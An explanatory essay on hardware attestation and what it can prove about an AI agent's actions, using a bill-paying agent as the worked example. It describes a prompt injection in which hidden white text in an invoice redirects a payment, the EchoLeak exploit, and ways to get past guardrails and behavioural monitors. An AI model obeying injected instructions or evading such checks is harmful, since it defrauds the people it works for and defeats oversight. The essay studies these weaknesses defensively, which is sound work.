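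The attacked processors always encrypt the same value at the same address in the same way. Somebody who watches the traffic can therefore notice repetitions and gradually work out what a program is doing, without breaking the cipher. The attacker must also have compromised the server's operating system kernel, and the attack takes about three minutes (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*).

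An intruder in a data centre would find those conditions hard to meet, but the server's operator can meet them easily because it already controls the hardware and the kernel. Customers buy confidential computing to protect themselves from the operator.

The most serious result was the theft of attestation keys, some of them from fully updated machines that still passed Intel's or AMD's checks. The researchers used stolen keys to pass Nvidia's attestation for graphics processors while running the work outside the protected environment. Unless the customer's verifier accepts only known machines, an attacker could do this by buying one suitable server and attacking it at home, without breaking into a cloud company.

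Two related attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had become public a few weeks earlier. They worked on older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on DDR5. WireTap recovered the attestation key of a machine with Intel's SGX, which isolates single programs. Battering RAM's device redirected memory accesses instead of only monitoring them, and it defeated the protections of both SGX and AMD's confidential virtual machines. Apple's tree of anti-replay values addresses similar tampering in the Secure Enclave, but it covers only a small region of memory. Extending such a tree to all of a server's memory would slow the machine down.

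SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that both companies issued advisories. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company "does not plan to provide mitigations" because physical attacks are out of scope for the product.

AMD's answer is consistent with its earlier technical documents, which excluded such attacks. But a customer who had read only that confidential computing protects data from the cloud company would reasonably have expected more. The remaining promise is protection against an operator who attacks only through software.

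Confidential virtual machines have also needed security fixes. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, the first software attack to defeat the integrity protection of AMD's confidential virtual machines, in 2023, and two attacks on Intel's TDX in 2024. In February 2025 Google reported that AMD's processors used an insecure hash to check signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor, so an attacker could load malicious microcode that AMD had never signed.

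### Where the failures came from

| Failure | Main source | Access needed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustZone bugs, 2013–2018 | Code inside the protected area | Malware on the phone | Software updates |
| Old trusted applications | The vendors' handling of updates | Control of Android | Counters on newer phones; some older ones remain exposed |
| Samsung's wrapped keys | Key handling | Privileged malware | Software updates |
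| checkm8 and usbliter8 | The main processor's start-up code | The device and a cable | A new device |
| Secure Enclave boot flaw | Code inside the protected area | The device and a second exploit | A new device |
| TEE.fail | The isolation mechanism | The server and its kernel | None planned by AMD |

On phones, the code inside the protected area has failed far more often than the barrier around it. TrustZone's NS bit mostly worked, but the software behind it accepted bad requests. This supports Apple's preference for a small amount of code under one company's control, and checkm8 alone did not compromise the separate Secure Enclave. But some of the difference in known bugs may be because more people could examine TrustZone. Researchers have had many TrustZone systems to study, one of them with public source code, while Apple encrypted sepOS for years.

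On servers, the weak point has been the isolation itself, at least against someone with access to the machine. More careful programming inside a confidential virtual machine does little to stop an operator from reading its memory from outside. The attack on AMD's firmware TPM was similar, and required physical access to the laptop.

Mishandled keys caused fewer failures than ordinary bugs, but each had wider effects. Malware that exploits a trusted application compromises one phone, while an attestation key stolen from a server, or leaked from a phone factory as Android keys were, lets an attacker forge attestations for any number of machines that don't exist. A verifier should therefore worry more about leaked keys than their share of bug reports suggests.

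None of these studies found a vendor deliberately misusing its position, which is mildly reassuring, but they weren't designed to find that. Researchers can find a firmware bug by examining any of the millions of copies that contain it, but a false certificate for one target or a key copied in a factory leaves no trace in an ordinary phone.

Suppose that each act of misuse had a 1% chance of ever becoming public. Fifty such acts would then have a probability of

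0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

of leaving no public trace at all. The 1% is invented, and nobody knows the real figure. But with anything like it, a clean record is what outsiders would probably see whether vendors had never abused their power or had done so dozens of times.

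## What a hardware signature shows about an AI agent's action

A copied key or a false certificate does harm when somebody acts on a signature that depends on it. Suppose a small company uses an AI agent on a Mac laptop to pay its bills. The agent is a program that asks a language model what to do next and then does it. An email arrives with an invoice for €18,400 from a supplier called Harbour Print, and the agent asks the company's bank to pay. The bank replies with a random challenge. The agent puts the amount, the account number, the invoice number and the challenge into one message, and the Secure Enclave signs the message's hash with a P-256 key. The bank checks the signature against the public key the company registered last year and finds that the signature is valid.

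### Seven claims in one payment

The bank would like to conclude all of the following:

1. This key signed this request.
2. The company's laptop holds the key.
3. A person at the company approved the payment.
4. The company's own agent program, unaltered, made the request.
5. The model that the company had chosen decided to make it.
6. The instruction behind it was genuine.
7. The payment was right: the company owed the money, and the account belongs to Harbour Print.

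The signature proves only the first claim. The second depends on registration. Apple's App Attest could certify that the key is in genuine Apple hardware, but it doesn't support background processes on a Mac. If the agent runs in the background, the bank has to trust the company's claim that it registered a Secure Enclave key rather than one stored in an ordinary file.

Other hardware supports a different selection of the claims.

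| Claim | Secure Enclave | TrustZone service | TPM quote | Attested confidential virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This key signed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| This device holds the key | Only with Apple's certificate or careful registration | Yes, with Key Attestation, though not which phone | Yes, with certificates for both the TPM and the laptop | It shows a genuine chip, but not whose server |
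| A person approved | Partly, if each signature needs a fingerprint | Partly, and better if the secure world also draws the screen | No | No |
| This agent code ran | No | No, unless the agent is itself a trusted application | Partly, if the system measured the program as it started | Yes, for code in the measured image |
| This model chose the action | No | No | Not if the model runs elsewhere | Only if the model also runs in attested hardware |
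| The instruction was genuine | No | No | No | No |
| The payment was right | No | No | No | No |

Most laptops cannot prove the fifth claim because the model usually runs in a data centre and the laptop receives only text. The laptop's chip cannot identify the weights that produced the text.

Moving the agent into a confidential virtual machine helps most because the bank can then compare the agent's program with an approved version. But the emailed invoice and the accounting system remain outside that machine. Forough and colleagues describe a well-protected single agent as having its core program, local memory, credentials and tool-use checks inside the protected boundary, with external storage and tools outside it or only partly covered. They found no widely established framework that protects an agent from end to end.

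### A valid signature without a stolen key

An attacker doesn't need to extract the key from the chip to steal the bank's money. Malware in the kernel may be able to use a copy of the wrapped key, or it can wait for the agent's request and change the account number just before the chip signs it. The bank's challenge prevents the attacker from replaying an old payment but not from making a new one, because the malware can get a fresh challenge the same way the agent does.

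The Secure Enclave can't detect the change. It signs a 32-byte hash, which looks random whether the payment goes to Harbour Print or to a thief. Even if the enclave received the whole message, it would have no copy of the company's books to compare it with.

A manipulated agent is harder to deal with because there may be no malware. The invoice might contain a line of white text on a white background saying that Harbour Print has changed banks and giving a new account number. A language model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text, so it may follow the line as if the company had written it. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak sensitive data without the user doing anything.

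*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a "hijacked authorized agent". The agent logs in with valid credentials and uses permissions the user really has. In the invoice example, the operating system, the agent program and the model are also genuine, so every measurement would match the expected value.

### What a fingerprint adds

The company could require a user-presence check, here an employee's fingerprint for each signature, which malware in macOS can't fake.

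Requiring a touch on the sensor for each signature is a real improvement. Malware can no longer send forty payments while nobody is using the device, because it has to wait for somebody to touch the sensor each time.

The window that asks for the fingerprint is drawn by macOS, not by the Secure Enclave. Malware in the kernel can display "€18,400 to Harbour Print" and send the Secure Enclave the hash of a payment to someone else, so that the chip signs a payment the employee never saw. The bank can conclude only that an enrolled finger was on the sensor while this hash was waiting for a signature, not that an employee approved this payment.

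ARM's 2009 argument for protecting the display as well as the key applies here. If the secure world of a TrustZone device displays the amount and account number and reads the confirmation, malware in Android can't show one payment and have the device sign another. A bank can get part of this benefit without special hardware by sending the payment details to the employee's phone, since an attacker would then have to control both devices.

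Neither arrangement helps with the altered invoice. The screen would accurately show the account number the agent is about to pay, but the employee would have to notice that it isn't the usual one, and someone who approves sixty payments a day probably won't. The check also defeats much of the company's purpose in using an agent, which was to stop handling each bill by hand.

### Binding an action to the state of a machine

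Sokolov addresses a different problem, which is that an agent's log doesn't show what software wrote it. He starts with an "action evidence package", a signed, append-only record of what an agent did, who authorised it and what resulted. If the operator has quietly replaced the model or switched off a safety filter, the altered software can still write and sign a tidy record. He compares such a record to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew, and proposes adding the equivalent of a flight recorder sealed by the manufacturer.

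In his experiment the recorder is a TPM quote. A quote has a field for outside data, normally just the verifier's challenge. Sokolov put the hash of the action's outcome there as well. In outline:

quote = Sign(registers, H(outcome), challenge)

A simulated start-up filled registers 0 to 3. Register 3 held a digest that stood for the model, so changing the model would change the register. The checking program then tested the signature, the outside data and the registers in four cases.

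| What Sokolov presented | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The expected software and a fresh challenge | Attested | Everything matches |
| A different digest in register 3, as if someone had swapped the model | Contested | The signature is valid but the registers differ from the reference |
| The first quote again, in answer to a new challenge | Expired | The quote contains the old challenge |
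| A forged outcome with the first, genuine quote | Rejected | The outcome's hash isn't the one in the quote |

The last case is the most useful for the payment. If the company later told an auditor that the agent had paid €1,840, the quote for €18,400 would contradict that claim.

The TPM was an emulator on a single developer's workstation, so whoever controlled the workstation also controlled the keys. Sokolov calls the result a feasibility demonstration and says it supports no conclusion about real hardware. The action record was synthetic, and the digest in register 3 didn't come from an actual model file. The checking program also skipped the endorsement certificates, the part of the process where a vendor's honesty matters. The four verdicts were predictable from how hashes and signatures work, but the experiment does show that standard TPM tools can do the binding without new cryptography.

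A full verdict in Sokolov's scheme has two parts. The action record shows whether the action was Authorised, Unauthorised or Indeterminate, and the quote shows whether it was Attested, Contested or Expired. The tests covered the three of the nine combinations in which the action was Authorised. Sokolov is most interested in Authorised with Contested, where the log looks clean but the hardware evidence contradicts it. The altered invoice would probably get the best verdict, Authorised and Attested, even though the money went to a thief.

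The binding also doesn't help the TPM detect a break-in after start-up. An attacker who has taken over the running system can invent an outcome and get a valid quote for it.

An auditor also cannot settle the matter by running the model again, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and may give a different answer for the same invoice. Sokolov points out that repeating a run would require a record of the model's settings and the starting state of its random number generator. It would also require the same numerical software and hardware behaviour, because processors that add numbers in parallel can round them differently.

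### Proving that a guardrail ran

A guardrail is software that inspects an AI agent's messages or tool calls and blocks the ones it classifies as unsafe. Someone who uses another company's agent online can't see whether the advertised guardrail is switched on. Some developers would like to prove that the guardrail ran while keeping their agent's design private.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system for this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and send messages on its owner's behalf. They ran it in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which isolate a program from the rest of a rented server. It works as follows:

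1. The enclave loads and measures a public wrapper program that contains the guardrail and its settings.
2. The developer's private agent loads afterwards, and the enclave doesn't measure it.
3. The wrapper passes the user's message x through the guardrail and the agent, and produces a response r.
4. The enclave signs its measurement of the wrapper together with H(x, r), a hash of the message and the response.
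5. The user compares the measurement with one calculated from the public code, recomputes the hash, and checks the signature against Amazon's certificate.

The researchers simulated cheating by changing a line of the guardrail's code (10 trials), a random byte of the attestation (100 trials) and the response (100 trials). Verification failed every time, as it should have. These tests show the implementation works, but a determined attacker would look for a way around the wrapper.

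Running the agent and guardrail this way took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server. Producing the attestation added about a tenth of a second and checking it took 5 milliseconds, delays that would hardly bother a person in a chat.

The cost is more noticeable. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, about 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small server that can run OpenClaw without the protection. That is roughly $140 a month instead of $8. Most of the difference comes from needing a bigger machine, because the whole enclave has to fit in memory. A developer who already rents a machine of that size would pay much less extra.

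The proof says nothing about how good the guardrail is. On a public collection of chat messages, the content guardrail, Llama Guard 3, had a precision of 0.59 for unsafe content, meaning that 59% of what it flagged really was unsafe. Its recall was 0.54, meaning that it caught 54% of the unsafe content. The usual combined score, F1, is

2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) ≈ 0.56

This guardrail would let through 46 out of 100 unsafe messages, each with a valid proof that the guardrail had run. Because the guardrail's code is public, a dishonest developer could also try out wordings in private until one gets past it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that carries a valid proof and still misleads its readers. They warn against advertising the system as proof of safety.

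The unmeasured agent is another weakness because it might bypass the guardrail if it can run commands inside the enclave. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to prompts that can't execute anything.

The models also ran outside the enclave. The agent used GPT-5.1 through an outside service, and the guardrail sent its queries to Llama Guard through a second one. The attestation shows that the wrapper requested a safety judgment, but the user has to trust the operator of the second service to have run the right model. Jin and colleagues leave the verifier to decide whether to trust that operator.

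A proof of this kind would be more useful if the check were simpler. The bank could ask for proof that the agent's wrapper blocks every payment to an account that isn't on a list of approved suppliers. Anyone can read that rule and see what it guarantees, and it would block payment of the altered invoice. The measurement would have to cover the list as well as the code. Otherwise, the attacker could add an account to the list.

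### TRACE: a neutral format with vendors' keys

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a proposed common format for recording AI agents' actions. If every company used a different format, a bank would need separate software to check each company's records. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, announced on 25 August that the confidential-computing company OPAQUE had contributed TRACE. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute helped develop it.

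The project's own summary, *TRACE v0.1* (2026), includes a sample record that happens to be for a payments agent. These are its main fields.

| Field | What the sample states | Whom the bank has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a hash of its weights | Whoever runs the model |
| Runtime | An AMD confidential virtual machine and its measurement | AMD |
| Policy | The hash of a set of rules, in "enforce" mode | The authors of the code that applies the rules |
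| Tool transcript | The hash of a log of three tool calls | The authors of the code that wrote the log |
| Appraisal | A verifier's favourable verdict | The verifier |
| Transparency | An entry in a public append-only registry | The registry's operator, unless outsiders check it |

Signing all these fields together prevents an operator from later combining Tuesday's tool log with Monday's policy, but it doesn't make every field equally reliable. A company that rents a closed model over the internet never has the weights, so it can't calculate their hash and would have to repeat what the provider reports. The policy and transcript fields contain only hashes, so the bank can't learn anything from them until someone shows it the rules and the log.

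The sample's issue time, written as a count of seconds, works out to 23 June 2025, while its registry entry is dated 23 June 2026. This is surely a slip in an illustration, but a signature would have preserved the mistake just as it would a correct date.

The agent on the laptop couldn't use this version, which lists only Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines and Nvidia's H100 graphics processor. It doesn't include the Secure Enclave, TrustZone or TPMs.

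Imran Siddique of OPAQUE says that under the Linux Foundation "no single company gets to define what counts as proof". This is fair as a description of the format, because the foundation can decide what a field means and stop one company from changing it for its own benefit. But the foundation doesn't make chips or certify their keys. A bank that checks the sample record still has to accept AMD's root certificate, and if AMD's key had signed a false certificate, a false TRACE record would pass.

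Existing verification software has the same dependence. Secret Network's *Trust Model* describes a tool for checking confidential virtual machines that has Intel's and AMD's roots built in. For Nvidia, the tool downloads the current keys from the company over an ordinary secure web connection, because Nvidia doesn't publish the root certificate for its attestation service.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) quotes OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, as saying that with TRACE "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did". The claim about proof is too strong. Mboizi (2026) notes in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* that a record can't show that a model's decisions were correct, safe or lawful. According to the project's documentation, TRACE also doesn't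 protect the hardware against side-channel attacks or record the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer.

A rival draft, *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), covers some of what TRACE leaves out. It defines a format for an agent's messages, tool calls and reasoning traces. An investigator with such a record could find the hidden line in the invoice and see whether the model mentioned it. But the record would also contain a lot of the company's confidential correspondence, and a model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable account of why it acted.

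TRACE is new, and nobody yet knows whether banks or regulators will accept it. The Linux Foundation counted nearly 135,000 downloads of the TRACE software in ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. According to the announcement, an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI would host the technical work. Infosecurity Magazine later corrected its report after learning that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mention of the group.

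### Checking behaviour as well as code

A hijacked agent does the wrong thing while running the right code, so some researchers check what it does. Li and colleagues built a system called AEGIS for the large shared computers that scientists use. Each agent gets a profile of the files, network addresses and tools its task requires, with limits on how much data it may send. A monitor in the Linux kernel tracks the agent's actions and sends a signed report every second to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. If the agent breaks a rule, the verifier can slow it down, cut off its access or stop it.

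In tests on a real machine, AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack that the researchers wrote, in each of three trials, and raised no false alarms on 42 harmless actions. These results are encouraging, but the sample is small. If the actions were independent, a true false-alarm rate as high as 7% would still produce no alarms in 42 actions about one time in twenty. When the researchers tested the components separately, only an optional list of known malicious patterns caught the attack that used a compromised tool.

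Detection took about half a second, and by then the agents had sent between 50 and 519 bytes. That is a tiny part of a large scientific dataset, but a payment order fits easily into 500 bytes, so the bank's money could be gone before the alarm. Payments therefore have to be checked before they are signed.

A behavioural profile for the invoice agent might allow payments only to known accounts, up to €20,000 a day. That would block the altered invoice, but not a false invoice from a real supplier for work nobody did. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the profile, and say that people should review the profiles where the stakes are high.

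The monitor's reports are also meant for the computer's operator, who is assumed to be honest. No hardware attests that the monitor is genuine. To convince a bank that doesn't trust it, the company would have to run the monitor in attested hardware. The hardware's signature would then show that the monitor was genuine, and the monitor's report would describe what the agent did.

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, propose that the organisation receiving a request check what the agent is running. The agent's home organisation signs a statement of the agent's approved model, tools and system prompt (the model's standing instructions). Each request carries a report of what the agent is running now, and the receiver compares this report with the signed statement. An ordinary identity check would miss a swapped model, because the agent's key and certificate stay the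 same.

The tests covered 14 attacks on five models in a simulated group of organisations. With every defence on, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84%. It rose from 0% to 100% for attacks that swapped the model, and from 27% to 100% for those that altered the system prompt. However, the reports were comparisons within a single program rather than hardware signatures, so a dishonest operator could write anything in them. The check also doesn't cover instructions hidden in the data, such as white text in an invoice.

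ATI's simulation also checked the configuration only once, where a request first arrived. If the invoice agent passes the job to a second agent and that one calls a third, neither gets the same check. A speaker's slides from June, *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026), list hardware proof at each handoff among the unsolved problems.

### When the vendor is a party to the dispute

All the hardware-backed designs above rely on checking a signature against a vendor's certificate, so a falsely certified key can defeat any of them. Someone with such a key can copy the bank's challenge into a record, fill in approved measurements, name any model, claim that an employee approved, and sign. The bank can't detect the fraud by examining the record more closely, because the false statement is in the certificate. An attestation key stolen from a genuine server, as in TEE.fail, allows the same fraud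 without any wrongdoing by the vendor.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, lists this as a threat in its *CRAF Annex C Threat Model* (2026). An attestation service run by a cloud company or hardware vendor could be "compromised, coerced, or adversarial", and could issue valid-looking tokens for the wrong machine or withhold them.

How much trust in the chip's vendor matters depends on who is in the dispute. If the bank only wants to screen out altered agents, or the company wants to find which of its laptops is misbehaving, the vendor has no reason to interfere. The same is true if the company denies that its laptop sent the request and the bank says it did. Apple gains nothing from either answer and has no reason to risk the credibility of its certificates over €18,400.

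The situation is different if the company blames the agent's maker. Suppose Apple supplied the agent, and the company says it followed hidden text in an invoice that any sensibly designed program would have ignored. Apple responds with a record showing that an employee approved the payment by fingerprint. Apple would then have made the chip, certified the key, written the system that drew the approval window, and supplied the agent whose actions are in dispute. Sokolov's flight recorder is somewhat less appealing here, because the same company would have made both the recorder and the aircraft.

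Google and Microsoft could be in the same position as Apple. Google makes phones and AI models and controls the root certificate for Android's attestations. Microsoft designed the Pluton security processor, makes Windows, helped develop TRACE and publishes a toolkit for governing agents. Microsoft's *AGT Conformance* names a TRACE record as the hardware proof for companies subject to EU rules on AI and on the resilience of financial firms' computer systems.

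Relying on the vendor's records can be a problem even if the vendor forges nothing. The vendor decides which events its software records, how long it keeps the records, and perhaps whether to release them. If a bug made the approval window show the wrong account number, Apple could present the record in good faith and still be wrong.

The bank can guard against later forgery by keeping the signed record from the day of the payment, which responds to a challenge the bank chose. A vendor that wanted to change the story a year later would have to explain why its version differs from the bank's. An early draft on the website of the internet standards body IETF assigns this record-keeping to an "evidence custodian", independent of the agent's operator, which holds an append-only chain of records and issues receipts for them. The vendor could then cheat only by falsifying the record before it knew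 there would be a dispute. A second attestation of the same machine, from an unrelated vendor, would make even that harder. None of these measures can recover an event that the software never recorded.

Defenders of evidence that relies on trusting the hardware vendor can reply that the bank's realistic alternative is the company's own log, which an administrator could rewrite alone in a few minutes. A hardware-signed record is harder to fake because the company would need a stolen key, a flaw in the software or the vendor's help.

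Some invented figures show how much this is worth. Suppose that when an employee really has approved a payment, a record says so 99% of the time. If nobody approved, an editable log kept by an interested party might still show an approval 30% of the time. The log's entry is then

0.99 / 0.30 = 3.3

times as likely to appear if the approval was real as if it wasn't. If attestation by an uninvolved vendor reduces false approvals to 1%, the ratio is 99. If the vendor has something to lose, and the figure is 10%, the ratio is about 10. That is still three times better than the log, but with a tenth of the force the evidence would have had from a stranger to the dispute.

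The reply is strongest for the laptop, where the company would have to defeat the Secure Enclave or the software around it. It is weaker for a server whose operator can buy the equipment for TEE.fail, unless the bank accepts only machines it already knows. If the vendor also runs the server, the attestation and the log come from the same company, so a court should ask for the copies that other people kept.
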